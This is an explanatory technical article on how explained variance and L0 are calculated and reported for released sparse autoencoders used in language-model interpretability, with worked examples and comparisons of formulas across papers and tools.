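# Quality reporting for released sparse autoencoders: explained variance, L0 and model cards

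## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does a release contain?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that encodes one of a language model's internal vectors as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then decodes that list into an approximation of the original vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs hoping that each non-zero number will represent something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. They began using the method widely in late 2023, on small language models. Within about a year, Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind to its openly available Gemma 2 models (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

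Many teams publish the SAEs they train, usually with a few quality figures. Two especially common ones are explained variance, the share of the variance in the original vectors that the reconstruction captures, and L0, the average number of non-zero entries per token. How much a user can conclude from these figures depends on how an SAE works and what its makers hope to find with it.

### Activations, and neurons that carry several concepts

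A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes vectors of numbers, and these are the activations. The residual stream is the running total to which all the layers add. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

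Here h_0 is the token's initial vector. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and MLP_k is the output of that layer's multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Researchers can record the residual stream, or an attention or MLP output before it is added to the stream. The place where they record is called the hook point, and an ordinary SAE is trained at just one, such as the residual stream after layer 12.

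Each number in an activation inside an MLP is the output of a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

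The usual explanation is superposition. A network may hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a combination of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. Features stored this way interfere, because when one is active, its neighbours also appear weakly active. The network can filter out a little of this noise, and interference from several features rarely adds up if they seldom occur together.

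Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this applies to real networks. Superposition also may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

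### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

If concepts are directions, an activation should be roughly a weighted sum of a few of them, and an SAE is a device for finding that sum. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical report on Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, give the standard form:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The activation x has n numbers. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one latent (a learned unit of the SAE) and gives a score for how well x matches that latent. The bias b_enc shifts the scores, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The result, f(x), has M numbers, one per latent. M is the width of the SAE and is normally much larger than n.

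The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the language model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, so a latent at zero contributes nothing. It then sums the results and adds a constant vector b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂.

For example, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) uses a width of 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual-stream activations each have 2,304 numbers. At that size, each of the two matrices holds about 38 million numbers. If 50 latents fire on a token, the reconstruction is the sum of 50 scaled directions, out of the 16,384 available, plus the constant.

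Training runs through a large sample of activations (8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues) and adjusts the matrices and biases to make this quantity small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation and those of its reconstruction. In the second term, S measures how far f(x) is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction error. A higher λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Without the sparsity term or a substitute for it, the task would be trivial, because a network wider than its input can copy the input.

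Some recipes add another term to the training loss to revive dead latents, which never or almost never fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

The training objective does not measure whether a person can interpret a latent or whether the language model uses that latent's direction for anything, so any interpretable latents are a by-product.

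### Latents are not features

A latent is a part of the SAE that anyone with the weights can inspect. It may or may not match a feature, which is a concept that researchers suppose the language model itself represents. Barez and colleagues define a feature more precisely, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it.

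The literature blurs this constantly. Bricken and colleagues write "feature" for the learned units, and plenty of software still does the same. McDougall and colleagues adopted "latent" to keep the two apart. (Even "feature" on its own is slippery: Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and didn't want to commit to any of them.)

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of increasing width trained on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily latent fired on it instead. This is called absorption, and it happens because the sparsity pressure favours one active latent over two.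 Someone who labelled the wider SAE's latent "female words" and saw it stay at zero on "Lily" might conclude, wrongly, that the language model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

### How the common architectures obtain sparsity

Nearly all released SAEs share the two equations above and differ in σ and the penalty. The original recipe uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values. It penalises this sum rather than the number of active latents because a count provides no useful gradient for training. However, the L1 penalty shrinks the values of active latents as well as reducing their number, which makes the reconstruction worse.

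TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, has no penalty. For each token, σ keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of active latents in advance.

A fixed k gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK pools the scores from a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest, so the number of latents can vary by token. Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling so that the result for one token doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

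JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the count of active latents directly and train the thresholds with an approximate gradient, because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

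Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term, but they still need one of the other methods to set most latents to zero (BatchTopK in the Gemma 2 2B experiments). The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full width. This keeps the early latents general and makes later ones less likely to absorb their cases. Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction, so ranking SAEs by explained variance would penalize Matryoshka SAEs despite the improvement in absorption.

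### The parts of a release

The essential part of a release is the weights, which consist of the two matrices, the biases and any thresholds. An accompanying configuration file records settings in a form that software can read. BayesianMonster's *sae_lens_final*, uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is close to the minimum. It contains 151 megabytes of weights, a 2.3-kilobyte configuration file and a small file of sparsity data, but no README.

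Most users load these files through a library such as SAELens, which fetches an SAE by its release name and an identifier like "layer_12/width_16k/canonical". The library accepts any vectors of the right length (the example in its documentation uses random numbers), so activations from the wrong layer won't raise an error.

One purpose of the README is to prevent that kind of mistake. On Hugging Face, the README is also the model card, a short document that describes what a model is, how its makers trained and tested it, and its limits. The card for *olmo 3 7b think saes*, for instance, specifies that the SAE for layer L takes entry L + 1 of the list of hidden states that the Hugging Face software returns. A user who took entry L would get a vector of the same length, 4,096 numbers, but from one layer too early.

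Larger projects add a technical report that covers the training method and evaluations. Some also share training logs, which track the loss and other quantities during training. SAELens users commonly keep these logs on Weights & Biases, a service for recording experiments. The public page for Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct* links to that site.

That page is on Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts SAEs along with a browsable page for each latent. These feature pages typically show passages on which the latent fires and the output tokens it makes more likely. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page defines a "set" as one or more SAEs made with the same method at the same kind of hook point across different layers, and a "release" as one or more sets, often everything from a single research paper. Feature pages can also be published without the autoencoder's weights. For example, Gao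 and colleagues published a viewer for their 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder but released autoencoders only for open models.

The main users are researchers who want to study a language model without paying to train a full suite of SAEs, and a growing share of the people who rely on an SAE had no part in making it. Researchers use SAEs to trace how a model arrives at an answer, look for the causes of hallucinations or of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Goodfire, an interpretability company that released SAEs for Llama models, also lists steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from basic research on SAEs, although it also announces the team's most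 comprehensive suite.

### No list of true features

Users want to know whether the latents match the language model's features, but nobody has a list of those features to check against. Elhage and colleagues could make this check on their toy networks only because they had invented the features themselves. For a real language model, users have to infer the autoencoder's quality from indirect measures.

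Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could evaluate autoencoders the way test loss evaluates other machine learning models, but found nothing satisfactory. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, on the theory that the best decomposition is the most compact. This measure didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones. They instead relied on reading examples by hand, checking how often latents fired, reconstruction error and toy models.

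Good reconstruction and low L0, even together, don't directly measure an SAE's success either. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per token, an extreme that real SAEs are nowhere near. Such an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each possible activation, but it would have no interesting structure. Two years after Bricken's team, McDougall and colleagues still saw "no consensus" on a reliable metric. They reported several: L0, the variance the reconstruction misses, how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and an automated score for how accurately written descriptions of latents predict where the latents fire.

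## What does explained variance measure?

Explained variance compares the error in an SAE's reconstructions with the total variance of the original activations. A value of 0.8 means that the error is a fifth of that variance. Researchers calculate explained variance in at least four ways, and the same SAE can get very different scores depending on the formula, tokens and text used.

### From squared error to explained variance

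Calculating explained variance starts with the squared error that training reduces, ‖x − x̂‖². Its average over many tokens is the mean squared error (MSE). Some software also divides by the number of entries in the activation (2,304 for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream), so two MSEs for the same SAE may not be comparable.

The MSE also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation and every reconstruction quadruples the MSE, although the match is no worse. This makes the MSE hard to compare across layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the average and spread of residual-stream vector lengths in GPT-2 small change from layer to layer. Llama 2 and Gemma show similar effects.

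Dividing by the total variance solves the problem of scale. The total variance is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, μ. With E standing for an average over tokens, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the explained variance are:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

Explained variance = 1 − FVU

The denominator is also the MSE of a baseline that outputs μ for every token. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE only matches this baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 0 to 1, but the formula also allows negative values, which mean that the SAE does worse than the baseline. For example, if every reconstruction lay in the right direction from the mean but three times as far from it as the original activation, the explained variance would be −3.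 A negative value is a good reason to check whether the activations come from the wrong layer or are on the wrong scale.

It's hard to say what counts as a good value, partly because explained variance usually rises when more latents can fire. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues say that people would typically read a value of 0.67 as reasonably strong.

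### Different formulas with the same name

Korznikov and colleagues use the formula above, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial data, where it goes by the name R². Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, put something else in the numerator. They add up the variance of the error in each dimension i:

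Explained variance = 1 − Σ_i Var(x_i − x̂_i) / Σ_i Var(x_i)

Variance is a spread around an average, so an error that is the same on every token has no effect on this version. An identity connects the two numerators:

E‖x − x̂‖² = Σ_i Var(x_i − x̂_i) + ‖E[x − x̂]‖²

The last term is the squared length of the average error, which only the squared-error formula counts.

In a two-dimensional example, one dimension of the activations has a variance of 100, and the SAE reconstructs it with a mean squared error of 1. The other has a variance of 1, and the SAE loses it entirely, always outputting its mean, so the error there is also 1. If both errors average zero, the residual-variance and squared-error formulas both give 1 − 2/101, or 0.980. If a constant vector of squared length 10 is then added to every reconstruction, the residual-variance formula still gives 0.980, but the squared-error formula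 gives 1 − 12/101, or 0.881.

The two formulas should nearly agree on the training data. If a standard SAE's reconstructions were off by a constant on average, training could reduce the error by adding that constant to the decoder bias b_dec, without changing any latent. A sizeable offset is therefore most likely to appear when the SAE is evaluated on activations unlike its training data. Users would want to know about such an offset, which is a reason to use the squared-error formula. The scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.metrics.explained variance score* similarly warns that the explained variance score doesn't account for systematic offsets and that R² is usually preferable.

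Using a ready-made function can also change the result. By default, TorchMetrics' *Explained Variance* scores each dimension separately and takes a plain average. In the example, the scores are 0.99 and 0, so the average is 0.495 instead of 0.980. Both numbers are correct. The pooled 0.980 is the share of total variance that the SAE captures, while 0.495 reflects the complete loss of one of the two dimensions.

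However, the average over dimensions depends on the choice of axes. If the two dimensions and their errors are all uncorrelated, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each new dimension a variance of 50.5 and an error of 1. The average then rises to 0.980, even though the activations and reconstructions are the same. The pooled formulas give the same result before and after the rotation. Averaging also fails when a dimension never varies, because calculating that dimension's score means dividing by a variance of zero. By default, scikit-learn gives such a dimension a score of 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 otherwise.

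SAELens and SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs, have used a fourth formula, at least in some versions. It divides the squared error on each token by that token's own squared distance from the mean, and only then averages over tokens:

FVU = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖² ]

Averaging per-token ratios gives more weight to tokens close to the mean. Suppose half of the tokens lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and have a squared error of 10, while the other half lie at a squared distance of 10 and have a squared error of 5. The pooled formula gives an explained variance of 1 − 15/110, or 0.86. The per-token ratios of error to distance are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3 and give an explained variance of 0.70. A token very close to the mean can have a very large ratio because its denominator is nearly zero.

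The mismatch has caused at least one false result. A researcher sorted activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, which is roughly like having an L0 of 1. This seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, a level that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match. But the researcher had used the pooled formula for the clusters and had taken the SAE figures from Neuronpedia, which used the per-token one. After finding the discrepancy, the researcher withdrew the claim. (The researcher had also forgotten to subtract the mean when calculating the variance, but correcting that barely changed the results.)

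When the same researcher calculated both versions for several SAEs, the two FVUs were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio differed between the two layers tested. Either formula may therefore work for ranking SAEs trained on one layer, but comparing layers, or figures from different papers, is riskier. The researcher contacted SAEBench's developers about adding the pooled version, so a figure from either tool may depend on the software version. SynthSAEBench, an extension of SAELens, already uses the pooled formula.

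### Large dimensions and first tokens

A pooled score depends mostly on the dimensions with the most variance. In the two-dimensional example, losing the smaller dimension lowers the score by only 0.01. If ten of the 2,304 dimensions in real activations held half of the total variance, an SAE that reconstructed those ten perfectly and explained 60% of the variance in the rest would score 0.80.

The training objective has the same bias because it also sums squared errors, so an SAE with a limited number of active latents will tend to use them for high-variance directions. But the language model's predictions may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. Someone who wants to know whether the reconstruction error matters has to test how the reconstruction affects those predictions.

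Individual tokens can also dominate the score. In many language models, the first token of a text has a much longer activation vector than the others. This token is often a special marker that begins every text. Its activation is identical every time because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so an SAE trained on it can learn to reproduce it with a single latent.

For example, suppose that the marker's activation has a squared length 1,000 times the variance of the other tokens' activations, which average to zero. The SAE reconstructs the marker perfectly and explains 70% of the variance in everything else. If the evaluator leaves out the marker, the explained variance is 0.70. Including it raises the pooled score to 0.85 with texts of 1,024 tokens and to 0.97 with texts of 128 tokens, because the marker makes up a larger share of shorter texts.

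Including the marker can also lower the score. If the SAE in this example had never seen the marker in training and output zero for it, the score on texts of 128 tokens would be 0.07. If the SAE reconstructed the marker well, the per-token formula would still give a score close to 0.70, because each token counts equally and the marker is only one in 128.

For this reason, it matters which tokens the evaluator masked (left out of the calculation). Luo and colleagues removed the beginning-of-text position from their training data. SAEBench masks the markers for the beginning and end of a text in all its evaluations, along with padding (filler tokens that make texts equally long), because some existing SAEs were not trained on these tokens. This is a fair way to compare SAEs, but the score doesn't measure how an SAE behaves on the masked tokens, which users will still encounter if they run it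 on whole prompts.

Looking at the spread of errors as well as the average is a simple way to notice that a few tokens dominate. Chaudhry and colleagues report the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their single-number metrics.

### Normalisation and the choice of text

Many teams rescale activations before training so that the same settings work across layers and models, often by dividing every activation by one constant. SAEBench used a constant that made the average squared length of the activations equal to 1, then folded it into the SAE's weights after training so that users could supply unscaled activations. This rescaling doesn't affect explained variance, because it changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

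If the release omits the constant, users can miscalculate explained variance. Suppose an SAE perfectly reconstructs activations that have been divided by 10. A user who divides the inputs by 10 but forgets to multiply the outputs by 10 before comparing them with the original activations will get an explained variance of only 0.19, assuming the activations average to zero.

Chaudhry and colleagues normalise each token separately, giving every activation vector the same length. This changes the score. Tokens with very long vectors no longer dominate, so the marker in the earlier example would have little influence even without masking. The SAE also no longer has to reconstruct differences in length between tokens. An explained variance of 0.8 on these activations doesn't imply 0.8 on the originals, even if someone restores the original lengths, because errors on long vectors then count for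 more.

Explained variance also depends on the text, which determines both the errors and the total variance. Suppose an SAE has an average squared error of 20 on a broad mixture of web pages, where the total variance is 100. Its explained variance is then 0.80. On a collection of Python programs, the activations might be more alike, with a variance of 60, and the same error would give 0.67. The SAE may also make larger errors on unfamiliar text, and a shift in the average activation can introduce a constant offset that the residual-variance formula leaves out.

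Such differences between training and evaluation are common. SAEBench's developers trained their own SAEs on 1,024-token passages from the Pile, a large mixture of sources, but the suite's core evaluation uses 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 512-token passages from OpenWebText. Chaudhry and colleagues used the Pile for both training and evaluation, holding back part of it for a final evaluation. Held-out text from the training collection is the best test of whether training succeeded, but someone who plans to study medical conversations, for example, would learn more from a score on those.

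### Direction, length and shrinkage

Explained variance combines errors of direction and errors of length. Two other common figures help to separate them.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. It is 1 when the two point the same way, even if the reconstruction is ten times too short, and 0 when they are at right angles. Luo and colleagues average it over tokens.

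The ratio of output norm to input norm measures how well an SAE preserves the length of its input. Chaudhry and colleagues divide the average norm of the reconstructions by the average norm of the activations, using the sum of absolute values as the norm. They call this the feature shrinkage ratio, and a value of 1 means the SAE has preserved the overall magnitude.

Cosine similarity and the ratio of the output's Euclidean length to the activation's can both be close to 1 for an SAE that has learned only the mean activation. Suppose the mean has a squared length of 9, and the activations vary around it with a total variance of 1, always at right angles to the mean and by the same distance. An SAE that outputs the mean for every token has an explained variance of 0, but its cosine similarity and length ratio are both 0.95. Neither of these two measures subtracts the mean, so when the mean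 is large, any reconstruction that includes it looks accurate.

Length deserves its own check because of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Suppose that an activation is 10 units long and lies exactly along the decoder direction of one latent, which has unit length. If the latent's value is f, the training loss is:

(10 − f)² + λf

The loss is smallest at f = 10 − λ/2, which is 9 when λ = 2. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 20, while f = 9 gives 1 + 18 = 19, so training favors an activation that is 10% too small. The penalty subtracts the same amount from weaker activations, so one of length 3 shrinks to 2, losing a third, and one of length 1 disappears. Longer decoder directions can't compensate if training keeps them at unit length, as Chaudhry and colleagues do.

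The decoder bias can correct the average shortfall, but the reconstructions remain too close to the mean, and this lowers explained variance only slightly. If an SAE shrinks every deviation from the mean by 10% and makes no other error, the squared error is 1% of the variance, so explained variance is 0.99. Even with 30% shrinkage, it would be 0.91.

A norm ratio below 1 doesn't prove that an L1 penalty is at fault, though. When an SAE can't reconstruct everything, the squared error is lowest if the output leaves out what the SAE can't predict, which makes the output shorter. If no rescaling around the mean would reduce the error, then:

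E‖x̂ − μ‖² = explained variance × E‖x − μ‖²

If the explained variance is 0.8, the typical reconstruction would therefore deviate from the mean by about 89% (the square root of 0.8) as much as the original does, even without a penalty.

SAEBench includes a measure that allows for this, called relative reconstruction bias:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x · x̂]

Here x · x̂ is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. γ is 1 when no overall rescaling of the reconstructions would reduce the error, and below 1 when they are too short. If every reconstruction is exactly 0.9 times the original, γ is 0.9.

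Chaudhry and colleagues keep the L1 penalty, which TopK and JumpReLU drop, but adjust its weight for each latent. Latents with consistently high activity get a much smaller penalty, down to about a tenth of the usual one. The method also adds a penalty on the squares of the latents' values to make training more stable. This second penalty causes some shrinkage too. In the one-latent case, with their version of the loss, it divides the value by 1 + 2λ₂, where λ₂ is the weight of the squared penalty. In a simple test on artificial data, the method left no dead latents, but explained variance was slightly lower.

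## What does L0 measure, and when can two L0 figures be compared?

As a formula, L0 is the average count of non-zero latents per token:

L0 = E‖f(x)‖₀

‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries in a vector. Two L0 figures are comparable only if the SAEs have similar widths, take the same activations as input and are run on the same kind of text.

### The average and the distribution

An SAE with an L0 of 50 could use 50 latents on every token, or 10 on half of the tokens and 90 on the other half. A researcher reading through all the active latents on a passage would have very different amounts of work in these two cases. In the BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, the distribution of active latents per token had a separate peak at the low end, which came from the marker at the beginning of each text.

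Unusual tokens can also raise the average. Suppose that an SAE uses 50 latents on every ordinary token, but 5,000 on a marker that was absent from its training data. If each text has 128 tokens, including one marker, the mean L0 would be about 89 with the marker counted and 50 without it, while the median would be 50 in both cases.

L0 also ignores the size of the values, so a latent at 0.001 counts as much as one at 50. This can matter during training, as in *SoftSAE* (2026), which chooses a different k for each activation. It first multiplies the latents by weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, because an all-or-nothing selection would block the gradients. The SAE can then store information in latents with tiny weights, bypassing the limit on active latents. To prevent this, the method later switches to an exact TopK.

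### Target L0 and measured L0

The target L0 is the value the SAE's makers aim for in training, and the measured L0 is the average the finished SAE produces on a sample of text.

For TopK, the two are practically the same if users keep the original k, because every token gets k latents. When Gao and colleagues increased k after training, reconstruction kept improving until k was slightly above its original value, then got substantially worse.

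During training, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token at k within each batch. After training, a threshold replaces this rule. It is calculated by taking the smallest non-zero activation in each of several batches and averaging them. The number of latents per token that pass this threshold may not average exactly k, especially on unfamiliar text, so L0 needs to be measured again.

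JumpReLU has no k to set, so in the original recipe developers adjust the sparsity weight λ and measure the resulting L0, which can take several compute-intensive runs. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the original JumpReLU paper used the SAEs closest to each desired L0, and so compared SAEs whose L0s differed significantly.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the usual penalty, λ‖f(x)‖₀, with one that has a target L*:

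λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

The original penalty always pushes the number of active latents down, whereas the quadratic penalty pushes it towards L* from either side, and more strongly the further away it is. McDougall and colleagues say the quadratic penalty's gradient roughly matches the original's when the count is twice L*, but the printed formula makes it four times as strong there. The formula also uses each token's own count, and the average squared gap between these counts and L* equals the squared difference between their mean and L*, plus their variance. If the training code follows the formula literally, the penalty therefore also discourages variation in the count between tokens.

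An SAE's final L0 can differ greatly from the target in its training settings, so the target is not a substitute for a measured value. An independently published suite of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma-4-E2B used an automatic controller to adjust λ, with a target L0 of 500. The final L0s were 493 at layer 0 and 518 at layer 1, but 1,141 at layer 7 and 1,151 at layer 8, both more than twice the target.

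### The trade-off with explained variance

Explained variance tends to rise with L0, because each additional active latent gives the decoder another direction to use. It also tends to rise with width, because a wider SAE has more directions available. Researchers usually show the effect of L0 with a trade-off curve, which plots reconstruction error against L0 for several SAEs of the same width.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to TopK SAEs of many sizes, trained on GPT-4 activations. For width n and k active latents:

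FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on n, so it represents error that extra width wouldn't remove. Subtracting the result from 1 gives these explained variances:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The wider SAE with k = 32 has lower error than the narrower one with k = 128, despite using a quarter as many latents per token. It still may not be the better SAE, because Gao and colleagues consider comparisons of error across widths unfair: a larger width loosens the information bottleneck. For instance, specifying which 50 latents are active takes about 486 bits with 16,384 latents and about 786 bits with 1,048,576.

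L0 also has to be compared with the size of the activation. The layer 8 SAE for Gemma-4-E2B has an explained variance of 0.97, but its L0 of 1,151 is about three quarters of the 1,536 numbers in each activation. A fixed set of 1,536 independent directions can reproduce any such activation exactly. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance, would explain at least about 75% of the variance with 1,151 components, and usually far more. An explained variance of 0.97 at this L0 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a sparse structure.

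The SAEs in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explain 92–96% of the variance in 320-dimensional activations, but their L0s are 335, 252 and 727. Two of the three use more active latents than the activations have dimensions. Gao and colleagues limit their formula to small k because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the size of the activation.

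An SAE can have a high L0 and still reconstruct poorly if its training goes wrong. The layer 3 SAE in the Gemma-4-E2B suite ended training with an L0 of 11,375 and an explained variance of only 0.75. Its makers recommend an earlier checkpoint, which has an L0 of 1,112 and an explained variance of 0.99.

### Can L0 be too low?

A lower L0 isn't always better. An SAE that never activates any latents has an L0 of 0 and is useless. Even when two SAEs have the same width and explained variance, the one with the lower L0 may not be better, because absorption can lower L0 by replacing two active latents with one.

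Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, make the stronger claim that an L0 below the number of features present makes the latents wrong. Suppose two features, A and B, have directions at right angles and a strength of 1. A appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent per token. If that latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4. If it instead mixes A and B in a ratio of 6 to 4, the errors are about 0.31 and 0.08, for an average of about 0.15. Training therefore favours a latent that mixes the two features.

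The argument extends to any number of features. Suppose latent i represents feature i correctly and is then tilted towards feature j by a small amount ε. On tokens where both features are present but only latent i is allowed to fire, the squared error falls by about 2εm_i m_j, where m_i and m_j are the features' strengths. On other tokens, the error rises by an amount proportional to ε², which is much smaller. Training would therefore move an SAE away from the correct latents even if it started with them.

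Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five features, two of which were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When the other four features were positively correlated with the fifth, their latents picked up a component of it. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the latents didn't mix features. The proof, however, predicts mixing whenever features occur together and the SAE has to leave one out, even if the features are uncorrelated. The results probably differ from it because the proof assumes an SAE without biases. A decoder bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so mixing only helps if a latent's own feature makes the missing one more or less likely.

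A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. At an L0 of 18, some latents did, but many were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the true features and held it to the same L0, and its error was 4.88. Someone using a trade-off curve to choose between these two SAEs would therefore reject the one built from the true features.

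Starting training with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, c_dec. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike and c_dec rises. On the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

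They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared c_dec with results from over 100 sparse probing tasks. Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents. Probing performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, just above the point where c_dec began to rise sharply. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100.

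However, this doesn't show that 200 is the true number of active features. Probing results depend on which concepts the researchers chose to test, and c_dec is sometimes nearly flat across a wide range of L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0s that are clearly wrong, especially low ones. Using it also requires training SAEs at many L0s. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

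An SAE may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0s than BatchTopK SAEs did, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

Earlier results from Gao and colleagues also suggest that probing works best at an intermediate L0. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, their probing scores rose and then fell as k grew, and were worse at k = 512. But simple explanations based on token patterns described the latents less well as L0 rose. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on an automated interpretability score. Chaudhry and colleagues treat sparsity in this field as a design choice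 that balances interpretability and reconstruction, rather than an unknown property of the data that training should recover. On that view, a user who wants short, readable explanations could reasonably choose a lower L0 than a user who wants a good classifier.

Later tests on artificial data give mixed support for the idea that there is a correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, with 34 active on average. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and found that an L0 of 25 suited most SAE types. A value below 34 makes sense because an SAE with fewer latents than features should only need to represent some of the active features. As L0 rose, latents fired on more of the tokens where their feature was present, but also on more tokens where it was absent.

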